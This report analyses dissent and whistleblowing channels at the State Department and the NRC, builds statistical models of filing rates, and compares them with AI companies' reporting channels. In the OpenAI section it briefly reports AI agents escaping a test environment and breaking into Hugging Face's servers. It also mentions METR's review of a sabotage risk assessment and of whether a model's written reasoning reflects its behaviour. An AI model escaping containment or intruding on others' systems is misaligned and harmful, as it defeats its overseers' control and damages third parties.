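The second survey, in August and September 2026, received only 1,061 responses. Its response rate would match the earlier survey's only if AFSA's active membership had halved. Membership may have shrunk, since the union can no longer collect State Department members' dues through payroll, but fatigue or fear could also have kept people from answering. Morale results hardly changed, with 97% reporting a decline (Heckman, 2026, *Shrinking diplomatic workforce fears career expertise being sidelined by political leadership*).

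The written comments address trust more directly. According to the summary in AFSA's *Trust is Gone* (2026), some respondents said that reports from the field must fit Washington's political views and that unwelcome news goes unreported. Others described political appointees checking up on them online and worried that the department would use AI to capture their emails. In October 2026, news outlets also reported that officials had asked candidates for promotion how they voted, which the department denied. *The Steady State Asks State Department Office of Inspector General to Investigate* (2026) called for an inquiry on behalf of more than 450 former national security officials.

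If ordinary reporting has become less candid, diplomats have more need of the Dissent Channel, which the department created for views that cannot get through by normal means, but they also have more reason to avoid it. Nobody outside the department can tell which effect is stronger, because it has published no count of messages for these years. A lower count could reflect a smaller workforce rather than less trust. AFSA estimates that as many as one in four members of the Foreign Service left in 2025. If the eligible workforce shrank by a quarter and the rest filed at the old rate, the long-run average of almost nine messages a year would fall to about seven.

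## Why do staff who disagree not file, and what does a low filing rate show?

Staff who disagree but do not file mostly say that they fear the consequences or doubt that anything would change. In 2015, 82% of the NRC staff who were unwilling to file cited fear. Federal employees who had seen wrongdoing and kept quiet were more likely to say that nobody would act. Neither finding explains a low filing rate, because the rate also depends on how many people have a serious disagreement. Three filings a year from 3,000 staff could mean that serious disagreements are rare, or that 99% of the people who have one stay silent. Adding a survey question about whether staff have had a serious disagreement would help show which is true.

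### Fear of the consequences

In the inspector general's 2015 survey, roughly 15% of respondents said they would not use the NRC's two dissent programs. When asked why, 82% of this group selected concern about negative consequences, according to the NRC's 2018 reprisal study. About one respondent in eight (82% × 15% ≈ 12%) therefore ruled out filing at least partly out of fear.

Respondents could tick more than one reason, so fear was not necessarily the main reason for all of the 82% who ticked it. They could also say that the process did not apply to their work, was difficult to use or was not independent enough, or that management would not consider their concerns fairly. The list had no option for "nothing would change" or "I would settle it informally", so anyone who thought filing was pointless had to pick the closest option or tick "other". The answers also leave out the 22% who were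 unsure about using the DPO program, who outnumbered those who had ruled it out.

After its 2009 survey, the NRC had explored these fears in more depth by hiring a firm to hold 20 focus groups with 115 employees. NRC's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Employee Focus Groups* describes considerable skepticism in some groups that filing was safe. After one participant used the Open Door Policy, which lets staff take an issue to any manager, his own manager told him never to do it again without talking to him first. A technical employee in a regional office said, "You can ruin your career if you use a DPO."

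Nobody in the groups had ever filed a differing professional opinion (DPO). A few participants knew one or two people who had but were not sure what happened to them afterward, though one believed that nothing bad had happened. Much of the fear was therefore second-hand. The absence of filers is not surprising, because at about 0.7 DPOs per 1,000 staff a year, 115 people with ten years' service each would be expected to have filed about 0.8 in total, which gives an almost even chance of finding none.

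### Doubt that anything would change

The best federal evidence on futility comes from the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB), which hears federal employees' appeals and studies the civil service. It surveyed employees about wrongdoing, such as fraud and waste, not professional disagreement. But it had an advantage over the NRC's survey because it could ask people who had seen wrongdoing and not reported it.

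MSPB's *Whistleblowing in the Federal Government* (1993) draws on a questionnaire that 13,432 employees answered in late 1992. About 18% had seen or obtained direct evidence of illegal or wasteful activity in the previous year, and half of those had reported it to someone other than a friend, relative or coworker. The others gave their reasons for not reporting, and could choose more than one.

| Reason for not reporting | Share who chose it |
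|---|---|
| I did not think anything would be done | 59% |
| I was afraid of retaliation at work | 33% |
| Reporting was too great a risk for me | 28% |
| I was afraid someone would disclose my identity | 20% |
| I did not have enough evidence | 15% |
| I was not sure whom to tell | 14% |
| Somebody had already reported it | 12% |
| I did not think anything could be done | 10% |

Far more people thought that the officials who received a report would choose not to act than thought they lacked the power to. Futility was also the main reason given by 53% of the employees who kept quiet in MSPB's 1983 survey, according to GAO.

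MSPB's published percentages for 1992 are consistent with fear being either much less common than futility or more common. Futility seems to be almost twice as common, but MSPB split fear of personal harm into three options. If the same people ticked all three, 33% of those who kept quiet were afraid. If nobody ticked more than one, 81% were.

MSPB's next large survey, in 2010, had more than 40,000 respondents, including staff at NASA and the State and Energy departments but not the NRC. This time MSPB asked everyone what would influence their decision to report wrongdoing. According to MSPB's *Blowing The Whistle* (2011), whether the agency would act mattered more than fear of unpleasant consequences. This evidence is weaker than the 1992 answers because most respondents were imagining a situation they had not faced, and people may like to think they would be brave.

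POGO's *Caught Between Conscience and Career* cites research that fear and futility are the main reasons people stay silent in every sector. Fear may play a larger part in dissent, which usually challenges the employee's own managers. In 1992, 92% of federal employees thought they would probably report wrongdoing by a contractor or vendor, but only 71% thought they would report a higher-level supervisor. This could help explain why fear was so prominent among NRC staff. Another reason could be that the NRC's consultants asked only people who had ruled out filing, who probably included the most fearful.

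Fear of reprisal also deters staff more when they expect a dissent to fail. An engineer who thinks a dissent has an even chance of fixing a dangerous flaw may accept the risk of a bad appraisal. If the chance is one in fifty, the risk may not seem worth it. Harrison found something like this in his 2018 interviews at the NRC. People who saw the programs more negatively seemed less likely to file, and a main cause of their negative views was the belief that the programs did not work.

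An agency might therefore get more people to speak up by showing that dissents change decisions, even if filing became no safer. The FDA's drug evaluation center offers some support for this, since its survey results improved because it made differing opinions much more visible, according to the benchmarking report that Harrison used. Similarly, participants in several of the NRC's focus groups suggested that the agency publish the number and nature of successful DPOs to dispel "urban legends".

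### Ignorance, effort and informal settlement

Lochbaum reported that 91% of NRC staff had heard of the programs by 2012, so few can have stayed silent because they didn't know about them. If the other 9% had known and had filed at the same rate as everyone else, filings would have risen from three a year to 3.3.

The NRC's 2014 assessment of its climate for raising concerns found that many staff were confused about which program to use and how. Administrative staff in the focus groups thought the two dissent programs were not intended for them, although any employee may file a DPO. This misunderstanding may not have prevented many filings, because administrative staff probably have fewer technical disputes.

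Of the reasons for not filing, effort has been measured least. MSPB did not offer it as an option in 1992, and the NRC's "difficult to use" covers only part of it. Time probably matters too. POGO reports that most DPO cases between 2005 and 2013 took 200 to 300 days to resolve, compared with the recommended 120. An inspector who wants an answer before a reactor restarts next month has little reason to start a process that will probably take more than six months.

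Some former senior officials told POGO that staff rarely file because they settle their disagreements informally. This is the most reassuring explanation for low use, and some evidence supports it. Many people in the focus groups said their branch chief would welcome an informal discussion of a dissenting view, though many also thought branch chiefs had very little power to change things. The 2014 assessment found that most staff were comfortable raising a differing view with peers, supervisors and managers, but were less comfortable the more senior the manager was.

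Reports of wrongdoing follow a similar pattern. In 2010, 33% of employees who had seen wrongdoing told their immediate supervisor, and 5% told their agency's inspector general. Most reports never reach a formal channel, whether or not the supervisor deals with them.

Harrison calls the number of disagreements that staff settle in the normal course of their work "not measurable". He is right that nobody records them, and it would be absurd to try, but an agency could estimate the number by asking a sample of staff.

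### Two unknowns behind every filing rate

A simple model shows why a low number of filings is so hard to interpret:

- Filings per year = number of staff × share with a serious unresolved disagreement × chance that such a person files

A serious unresolved disagreement is one that the employee thinks could affect the agency's mission and that ordinary discussion has not settled. Suppose an agency has 3,000 staff and receives three filings a year. These numbers are realistic for the NRC, where POGO found an average of just over three DPOs a year from 2010 to 2018. Each of the following situations would produce three filings a year.

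| Share of staff with a serious unresolved disagreement | Number of people | Chance that each one files |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3 | 100% |
| 1% | 30 | 10% |
| 4% | 120 | 2.5% |
| 10% | 300 | 1% |

Both rows have a filing rate of one per 1,000 staff. In the top row, the program works perfectly and hardly anyone needs it. In the bottom row, 297 people a year have a serious objection that they never put on record.

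Surveys of willingness narrow the range less than you might expect. In 2015, 62% of NRC respondents said they would use the DPO program in appropriate circumstances. Suppose that only these people ever file, and that the agency could reassure everyone else so completely that they filed just as often:

- 3 filings ÷ 62% ≈ 4.8 filings a year

That is still fewer than two per 1,000 staff. The calculation assumes that both groups have serious disagreements equally often, but some people may be unwilling to file because an earlier dispute went badly. Even if the other 38% had disagreements three times as often, filings would rise to only about 8.5 a year.

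So the reluctance that people admit to in surveys can't be the main reason the rate is low. Either serious unresolved disagreements are rare, or most people who say they would file don't when they have one. The second is easy to believe, because "appropriate circumstances" can mean whatever the respondent likes, and an employee can always decide that a particular dispute isn't serious enough.

### The question that would separate them

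An agency could find out which row of the table it is in by adding a question to its staff survey, such as "In the past 12 months, have you had a serious disagreement with an agency decision that discussion with your managers did not resolve?" If 4% of the 3,000 staff said yes, that would be about 120 people, and three filings that year would mean that about 2.5% of them filed.

This estimate would hold up reasonably well even if many staff ignored the survey. Suppose that 75% answered and 4% of them, or 90 people, reported an unresolved disagreement. If none of the 750 who didn't answer had one, the total would stay at 90 and the chance of filing would be 3.3%. If nonrespondents had unresolved disagreements at twice the rate of respondents, the total would be 150 and the chance would be 2%. In both cases, nearly everyone with a serious disagreement would have stayed out of the program.

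The survey should also ask what people did about the disagreement, since a DPO is only one option. POGO found that NRC staff filed almost 15 non-concurrences a year from 2010 to 2018. If the 120 people filed 15 non-concurrences and three DPOs, about 15% of them used a formal program. Others might have gone to the inspector general, tried a more senior manager or given up. The survey should ask those who gave up why, and the reasons it lists should include futility and effort as well as fear.

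People will disagree about what counts as "serious", so the 4% would be a rough figure. Someone who is afraid might also hide a disagreement from an employer's survey. Both problems matter less for tracking changes over time, as long as the survey's wording stays the same and fear does not change much.

MSPB has already used this approach for wrongdoing. It asked employees whether they had seen any in the past year and, if so, whom they told. Its figures for reports to inspectors general show how useful the two questions are together:

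- 1992: 17.7% saw wrongdoing × 5.6% of them told the inspector general ≈ 9.9 reporters per 1,000 employees
- 2010: 11.1% saw wrongdoing × 5.1% of them told the inspector general ≈ 5.7 reporters per 1,000 employees

The rate fell by about 43%, mostly because fewer federal employees saw any wrongdoing. Those who did were about as likely to go to the inspector general as before, and the drop from 5.6% to 5.1% is within the survey's margin of error. The fall in the overall rate therefore does not show that employees had become much more afraid to speak up. These are employees' own accounts, and some may have misjudged what they saw, but that was true in both years.

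The MSPB figures also suggest that people rarely use formal channels, even when they have something to report. If 5% of NRC staff with a serious disagreement filed a DPO, three filings would imply about 60 such people, or 2% of a workforce of 3,000. This is only a guess, since reporting a fraud and disputing a safety analysis are different acts. Silence is also common after harassment. The NRC's reprisal study reprints a federal task force's finding that roughly three in four people who experienced harassment never spoke to a supervisor, manager or union representative about it.

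### How much of a change is chance

Yearly counts this small vary a lot by chance, even if nothing about the agency changes. If filings are independent and average three a year over the long run, about 5% of years will have none and about 8% will have six or more.

Chance can also hide a real change. Suppose a new manager frightens staff so much that the true average drops from 3 filings a year to 1.5. There is still a 19% chance of three or more filings the next year, which would look normal.

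A year with no filings is weak evidence of trouble. If the average falls from 3 filings a year to 1.5, the chance of a year with none rises from 5% to 22%. If you had thought there was a one in ten chance that filings had halved, a year without any should raise that to about one in three.

Totals over several years are much more useful than single-year counts. An agency that averages three filings a year would expect 15 in five years and would get nine or fewer only about 7% of the time. If the average had halved, it would get nine or fewer about 78% of the time. The NRC receives almost 15 non-concurrences a year, so one year of them is about as informative as five years of DPOs.

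Chance also affects the estimate of how many dissenters file. Three filings in one year are consistent with a true average of about 0.6 to 8.8 a year. If 120 people have an unresolved disagreement, the probability that each one files could be from 0.5% to 7%. With 30 filings over ten years, and about 120 such people each year, the range narrows to 1.7% to 3.6%.

Even a perfectly measured fall in filings could mean either that fewer staff disagreed or that fewer of those who disagreed were willing to file.

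### Can more filings be a good sign?

The people Harrison interviewed in 2018 broadly agreed that filings can rise or fall for good or bad reasons, and they concluded that the number of filings does not measure how effective the programs are. The model supports the first point.

| What changes | Is it good or bad? | Effect on filings |
|---|---|---|
| Managers settle more disputes early | Good | Fall |
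| Staff become more afraid or cynical | Bad | Fall |
| Staff trust the program more | Good | Rise |
| The agency makes more decisions that its experts think are wrong | Bad | Rise |

These changes can also cancel out. If managers settled half of the 120 disagreements and the remaining 60 people became twice as likely to file, the agency would have improved a lot but would still receive three filings a year.

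Growing fear can also leave the number of filings unchanged. Frightened staff are less likely to file, but they are also less likely to raise a problem informally, so more disagreements stay unresolved. If the number of people with an unresolved disagreement grew from 120 to 150 while the chance that each filed fell from 2.5% to 2%, there would still be three filings.

A high count of reported errors can be a good sign, as research in hospitals suggests. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), Amy Edmondson, who studies how teams learn, compared medication errors in eight hospital nursing units. She expected the better-led units to have fewer errors, but the units where nurses rated their managers and teams higher had more recorded errors. A second researcher visited the units without knowing their error rates or survey results, and found that staff talked about mistakes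 more openly in the units with more recorded errors. Edmondson concluded that the better units probably did not make more errors but were more willing to report and discuss them.

The number of recorded errors, like the number of filings, depends on how many cases occur and what share of them come to light. In these units, the share that came to light seems to have varied more than the number of errors people made. But eight units is a small sample, and medication errors are far more common than formal dissents. Reporting a mistake also helps a nurse's team fix it, whereas filing a dissent usually means telling senior people that they are wrong. The study is good evidence that higher counts can come from a healthier workplace, but it does not establish that they usually do.

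MSPB's surveys show that reporting can become more common without becoming safer. Between 1983 and 1992, the share of people who reported wrongdoing they saw rose from 30% to 50%, while the share of those reporters who said they had experienced reprisal or threats rose from 24% to 37%. Together, these figures imply that about 7% of the people who saw wrongdoing in 1983 reported it and then faced reprisal or threats, compared with about 19% in 1992. MSPB thought that a stronger whistleblower law and programs that involved staff in solving problems might have encouraged reporting.

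Harrison's interviewees were right that a count of filings proves little on its own. They proposed instead checking at the end of each case whether the people involved had lived up to the NRC's values. This would help in judging how the agency treats filers, but it would leave out everyone who never filed, including employees who had a sound objection and did not raise it. Harrison himself identified that failure to raise a sound objection as one of the two outcomes the agency must avoid.

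### Which measures support a conclusion together

The number of filings is much more useful alongside survey data on what share of staff have a serious unresolved disagreement and why some of them did not file.

| Filings | Staff with unresolved disagreements | Main reason for not filing | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Few | Not applicable | Staff settle most disputes elsewhere and rarely need the program |
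| Low | Many | Fear | The program deters the people it exists for |
| Low | Many | Futility | Staff have seen too little evidence that dissents change anything |
| Falling | Steady | Fear or futility, and growing | Staff are losing confidence in the program |
| Falling | Falling | No change | Managers are settling more disputes, or decisions have become less contentious |
| Rising | Steady | Fear or futility, and shrinking | Staff are gaining confidence in the program |
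| Rising | Rising | No change | The agency is making more decisions that its staff dispute |

The first row needs an extra check. If few staff report an unresolved disagreement but many say they fear reprisal, staff may be hiding disagreements from the survey too. According to its reprisal study, the NRC has historically seen a possible need for management attention at a nuclear plant when 20% or more of employees fear retaliation for raising concerns. This is a rough benchmark and doesn't automatically trigger action. An agency above that level should be slow to take a low filing rate as a good sign.

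Filing counts and staff surveys also have to come from the same period, because attitudes can change quickly. Whistleblowers Blog's *Growing number of federal employees report an increase in discrimination* summarizes later MSPB surveys in which the share of respondents who perceived reprisal for whistleblowing rose from 8.1% in 2010 to 14.3% in 2016.

After a failure, investigators can ask who had doubts beforehand, whom they told and whether they filed, which provides a check that does not depend on staff surveys. POGO describes a 2009 review of the New York Federal Reserve Bank, a regulator of Wall Street banks. The review found that employees "saw issues but did not respond" before the financial crisis and were afraid of contradicting their superiors. The bank had no formal dissent channel outside the chain of command at the time, so there would have been no filings despite plenty of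 unspoken disagreement.

If investigators found that 20 people had serious doubts and one filed, that would suggest about a 5% chance that someone with serious doubts in that dispute would file. But they would be studying only decisions that went wrong, where dissent was missing or unsuccessful. After a decision fails, people also tend to remember their doubts as stronger than they were. Asking the same questions about a random sample of decisions that turned out well would make the estimate fairer.

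We can be fairly confident that fear keeps some NRC staff from filing, since about one survey respondent in eight ruled it out for that reason. But we can't tell from the published filing counts whether the agency is missing one dissent every few years or hundreds every year, because none of its published surveys seem to have asked how many staff have a serious unresolved disagreement.

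## What does this evidence imply for judging AI companies' dissent channels?

Outsiders can't yet tell whether staff at AI companies use or trust their employers' channels for raising concerns. Anthropic and OpenAI have published their policies, while Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published less. None of the five seems to publish a count of reports, a staff survey or figures on what happened to people who spoke up. A company's statement that it has received no reports would be weak evidence, because at the NRC's filing rate for differing professional opinions, a group of 300 people would file nothing in about 81% of years. An anonymous staff survey would be more informative, provided that the company didn't run it.

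### What five companies have made public

The broadest comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI developers. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence up to June 3, 2026, from public documents and the companies' answers to its questions.

| Company | What the public can read about its channel | Disputes the index lists |
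|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A full policy on breaches of its safety framework | No known retaliation cases |
| OpenAI | A full policy on raising concerns | Fired an executive who had opposed a planned adult-content feature, citing sexual discrimination |
| Google DeepMind | Google's code of conduct, which lists channels and forbids retaliation | An engineer claims Google dismissed him over his protest against military work, which Google disputes |
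| Meta | A code of conduct and a harassment policy, but not the whistleblower policy itself | Took legal action to hold a former director to a non-disparagement agreement |
| xAI | No policy, only a statement that staff may go to government agencies about imminent threats to public safety | Staff leaked documents about a project that used recordings of their faces |

The AI companies' channels are mostly for whistleblowing, not formal dissent. Staff use them to report that someone has broken a law, a company policy or a public safety commitment. A researcher who thinks the company tested a model too little before release may have no violation to report. OpenAI comes closer to covering this case, because it told the institute that its policy includes credible safety concerns even when no specific rule has been broken. But none of the five companies seems to have published anything like the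 NRC's DPO procedure, which includes an independent panel and a right of appeal. The institute gave Google half marks for a formal right of appeal and the others none.

Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its products, a forum where staff can suggest safety improvements, and an anonymous channel for reporting violations of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The published whistleblowing policy covers only the anonymous channel. According to *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), by the nonprofit AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), reports go through an outside company's platform to the executive in charge of the framework, or to Anthropic's president if they concern that executive. As with the Dissent Channel, staff have to trust a senior insider to be fair about work that insider is responsible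 for.

The institute also scored 29 features of each company's policy from 0 to 10. Anthropic averaged 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4, Meta 4.7 and xAI 1.0. The order of the first three means very little, since changing one feature from 0 to 10 would raise a company's average by 0.25 to 0.5 points. Google might belong in first place, because its four scores for protections specific to AI are all 10 but the table gives their average as 9. Correcting that would raise Google's overall score to 5.8.

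xAI's low score partly reflects secrecy, because the institute gave no points where it had no information. But the answers xAI gave in 2025, which appear in the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025), were not reassuring. Its private policy explicitly covered only breaches of the law, set no deadlines for investigations, and protected outside disclosures only if staff made them to a regulator.

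A company can also have a good policy and still treat critics badly. The Future of Life Institute called Meta's policy scores reasonable but thought the company had undermined them by enforcing the former director's agreement. Under an emergency arbitration ruling, she could be fined $50,000 each time she breaches the agreement.

### What outsiders know about use and trust

All nine companies scored zero for measuring how well their channels work, which would include tracking outcomes, retaliation and the satisfaction of people who report. AIWI's *AI Companies* reaches the same result for the six companies it rates, none of which publishes outcomes. A company may measure these things privately, and Anthropic has committed to internal and external reviews of compliance with its policy. But outsiders can't tell whether a company that publishes no figures has any.

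Publishing at least some figures is fairly common elsewhere. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54% published statistics about whistleblowing cases, usually in their annual reports. The Future of Life Institute names Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens as large companies that publish annual statistics.

AIWI's interviews suggested that a large share of current and former insiders did not know about or understand their company's channel. One person who answered its anonymous survey expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination" from using an official channel, and another found it uncomfortable even to ask about the procedures. The first comment resembles NRC filers' complaints of lower ratings and exclusion from work. But AIWI gives no percentages or number of respondents, and people who answer a whistleblower group's questions are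 probably more worried than their colleagues, so its findings are not comparable with the NRC's staff surveys.

A more formal survey is open to staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. AIWI developed it with Coventry University to ask about barriers to speaking up and how companies evaluate concerns. No results seem to be public, and AIWI says it will not compare or rank companies, so the survey may not help anyone judge a particular company.

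AIWI's survey also shows how hard it is for an outsider to survey staff without their employer's help. AIWI has no staff list, so it plans to remove impostors by asking questions that only insiders could answer and by looking for odd patterns in how people move through the form. On its web page, AIWI promises "no metadata collection" but then says it monitors metadata on survey completion. This may have an innocent explanation, but it could put off nervous employees who read the privacy terms closely, and they are the people AIWI most needs to reach. Companies can also object. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* quotes AIWI as saying that one AI company sent it a cease-and-desist letter over a campaign to ask employees about internal channels.

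The closest thing to data on filers is AIWI's set of case studies of six people who raised concerns at AI and other technology companies. In most of these cases, the person raised the concern internally first and went outside the company after that failed. This doesn't show that internal channels usually fail, because when a channel works, the employee has little reason to go public and the case never reaches a collection like this.

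Better figures exist for financial misconduct, and they suggest that internal reporting carries a real risk. AIWI reports that about 75% of the people who received whistleblower awards from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, in 2021 had tried to raise the matter internally first. Among the retaliation cases the SEC has documented, the share is 95%. If both groups came from the same population, people who reported internally first would be about six times as likely to face retaliation:

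- (95% ÷ 75%) ÷ (5% ÷ 25%) ≈ 6.3

The groups aren't really comparable, so the true ratio could be quite different. Much of the gap is probably there because managers can't punish someone for complaining if they don't know who complained. That is a good argument for anonymous channels, although anonymity makes it impossible to check what happened to the person afterwards.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

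In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and METR published its report in late August. On October 9, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust".

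OpenAI and the three researchers it fired disagree about the reason for the firings. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report, OpenAI said that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings were not about safety concerns or speaking out. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, which he considered part of his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable. The researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups said he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believes the company fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

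The dispute is over the last part of the NRC's four-part test for discrimination, whether a safety concern was any of the reason for the adverse action. On the other parts, the three worked on safety and say they put it first, OpenAI took an adverse action, and it knew about at least some of their communications. Outsiders can't settle the fourth part because OpenAI hasn't described the violations in detail. Both accounts could be partly true, since someone could break a confidentiality rule while doing safety work in good faith.

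The researchers wrote that they feared the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had chilled a culture of open disagreement. That could happen even if OpenAI's account is accurate, because colleagues who believe the researchers may keep quiet. The policy may add to the uncertainty, since OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it protects disclosures to any government agency that enforces laws, and METR is not one. In the index, published three months before the dismissals, OpenAI scored zero for protecting staff who report AI risks to outside safety bodies, while Anthropic and Google scored 10.

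We can't tell whether there was a chilling effect, or how large it was, without surveys that asked the same workforce the same question before and after October 9. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published an earlier survey, so a new one could show how many staff are afraid but not whether that number has grown.

### What the law requires

AI company staff have patchier legal protection than federal employees. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, from the think tank Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), explains that no federal statute protects private-sector whistleblowers by default, although some cover particular industries, such as railroads. LawAI notes elsewhere that California protects employees who report a violation of any law, either to a government agency or inside the company. This protection doesn't help an employee who thinks a lawful decision is unwise.

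Two newer state laws deal with AI directly: California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect in 2027. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, both bar developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against covered employees who tell the authorities that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that it has violated the law in question. Developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel for the same concerns, and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation and any action taken. The institute's index lists no matching provision in New York's RAISE Act, another state law on advanced AI.

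The monthly updates bring these channels closer to a formal dissent program because they oblige the company to answer. They may already have changed company practice. In 2025 OpenAI said its policy had no deadlines for acknowledging or investigating reports. In 2026, after revising the policy in January, the month California's law took effect, it said it would acknowledge a report within seven days and give an update within 30.

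The laws do less for outsiders, since the sections the institute summarizes require companies to update the person who reported but not to publish how many reports they received or how those ended. Illinois will also require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, but it is unclear whether auditors will examine the reporting channel. Both laws also set a high threshold for reports. A researcher who thinks a safety test was poorly designed may not believe that it creates a catastrophic danger, and a company could reasonably say that the required channel isn't meant for that disagreement. Diplomats who object to a policy face a similar gap in the law.

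### How far the comparison with agencies holds

Most of what outsiders know about the agencies' programs comes from inspectors general, congressional auditors and records requests. Without them, we would know little more about the NRC's program than about OpenAI's. Private companies have no inspector general and don't have to answer freedom of information requests. Agencies that nobody has pressed for figures, such as NASA and the Energy Department, publish about as few as the companies do, so a company's lack of published figures doesn't show that it has more to hide than an agency.

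The Energy Department's contractor employees are probably the best comparison for AI company staff, since both work for private companies on dangerous technology and face similar pressure from deadlines. The contractor employees have more legal protection, but GAO found that the department had seldom acted against contractors for retaliation. This is a reason to doubt that legal protection alone will make AI company staff feel safe.

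Pay works differently at AI companies, where staff often hold shares. An employee with valuable shares may risk far more than a bonus by falling out with the company. The Future of Life Institute records public disputes at OpenAI over clauses that could have let the company take back departing employees' equity. Shares might also make someone reluctant to delay a profitable release, or keener to prevent a disaster that would make them worthless. On balance, equity probably makes filing a dissent riskier for employees, but no published survey seems to have tested this.

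Filing a dissent is less risky for researchers who can easily change jobs, because a lower rating matters less to someone a competitor would hire next month. But leaving is also easier than filing. If AI researchers mostly leave when they disagree, a company could have few filings and good survey results because its critics have gone. Outsiders should therefore also ask for an exit survey like the one the NRC ran.

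Non-concurrence is a better comparison for AI companies than the DPO, because staff use it before a decision is final. A DPO can take six months or more, and by then an AI company may have released the disputed model and started on its successor. The equivalent of non-concurrence at an AI company would be a right to object on the record before the company signs off a model's safety assessment. NRC staff also file non-concurrences several times as often as DPOs, so a procedure like this would give outsiders more cases to count.

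The agencies' experience is most useful for deciding what to ask AI company staff. The NRC's surveys of DPO filers suggest that people can get a fair hearing and still suffer in their own branch. Surveys of AI company staff should therefore include separate questions about the people who handle reports and about employees' own managers.

### Why "no reports received" proves so little

While reviewing Anthropic's assessment of whether its Claude models might sabotage the company's work or cause other serious harm, METR asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the assessment or the evidence behind it. Anthropic replied in October 2025 that it had received no reports of noncompliance with its safety framework related to sabotage risks or mitigations, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

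How much should that reassure us? Suppose that 300 people know enough about the subject to report a problem, and that they file as often as NRC staff file DPOs:

- 300 people × 0.7 per 1,000 = 0.21 expected filings a year
- Chance of no filings in a year = e^(−0.21) ≈ 81%

Suppose we start out thinking it equally likely that the channel works as well as the NRC's or that everybody is too afraid to use it. A frightened group would never file a report, and a group like the NRC's would file none in 81% of years. A year with no reports therefore raises the chance that everybody is afraid only from 50% to about 55%, and five such years raise it to about 74%. The chance that a group like the NRC's would file nothing falls below 5% only after about 14 years.

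Nobody knows which rate of use to expect at an AI company, and the answer depends on that rate. The table includes two other rates from federal agencies and also shows results for a company ten times as large.

| Where the rate comes from | Filings per 1,000 staff per year | Chance that 300 staff file nothing in a year | Chance that 3,000 staff file nothing in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC DPOs | 0.7 | 81% | 12% |
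| NRC non-concurrences, 2010 to 2018 | 4 | 30% | Below 0.01% |
| Federal employees who told an inspector general about wrongdoing, 2010 | 5.7 | 18% | Below 0.01% |

A report of no filings is informative when a company has thousands of staff and a channel that takes everyday objections. If such a company received nothing for a year, its staff either don't know about the channel or don't want to use it. We should expect no filings from a small group, or through a channel that takes only grave allegations, whether staff are content or afraid.

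Anthropic's answer was narrower than the example because it covered only sabotage. If a tenth of all reports concerned sabotage, 300 people filing at the DPO rate would have about a 98% chance of filing no sabotage reports in a year. METR also recommended that Anthropic work harder to gather and document incidents, so that its claims of finding no concerning ones would be more convincing.

METR's review is also a useful example of how to check a company's answers. METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including one about whether training might have made the model's written reasoning a less reliable guide to its behavior. Anthropic first indicated that any such training pressure was negligible, but when METR asked for details, the company looked again and found that it might not have been. METR also got permission to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers.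 It had interviewed only one by the time it published, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. One interview proves little, but an outsider could use the same method to ask staff whether they know about the reporting channel and what they think would happen if they used it.

### Measures that would tell outsiders more

Four kinds of figures would let outsiders judge a company's channel much better than its written policy does.

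| Measure | What the company or an outside body should publish | What it would help to show |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous staff survey | Answers to fixed questions, including the share who don't know, and the response rate | How many staff are afraid, and how many have a serious disagreement they never filed |
| Counts | Reports, the number of people behind them, and the number of eligible staff and contractors | How much staff use the channel |
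| Time to decision | The typical and slowest times, the cases still open, and the share decided before the disputed release | Whether a report can affect the decision |
| Filers' later careers | Changes in ratings and pay a year after filing, against similar colleagues, and how many filers left | Whether managers punish filers |

The survey matters most, because it is the only one of the four that reaches people who never file a dissent. An outside body should run it and hold the answers, as OPM used to do for federal agencies. To ensure that only staff could answer, that body could give the company single-use codes to hand out at random. Neither side would then know who had which code.

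The Future of Life Institute's description of good practice includes an anonymized survey in which at least 70% of staff agree that "I can raise safety concerns without fear." The question is good, but 70% is a low bar. Workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant reached 70% on a similar question while the NRC was still keeping their reactor shut. A score of 70% could also mean that 30% are afraid, which is above the NRC's rough 20% benchmark for power plants. Publishing the full range of answers every year would be better, because readers could see how many people disagree and how many don't know.

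The institute also counts few public leaks as a sign of a good culture, on the theory that companies are fixing problems internally. Fear of dismissal would also reduce leaks. The index reports no whistleblowing incidents at DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that scored zero for its whistleblowing policy, but this is no more reassuring than an absence of filings.

The main objection to all these measures is that the numbers would be small. The survey would be affected least. In a group of 300 with a 75% response rate, 225 people would answer the question about fear, which is enough for a useful estimate. The survey would be worse at estimating how many people with a serious disagreement stayed silent. If 4% of staff had one, the group would include 12 such people, and about nine would answer.

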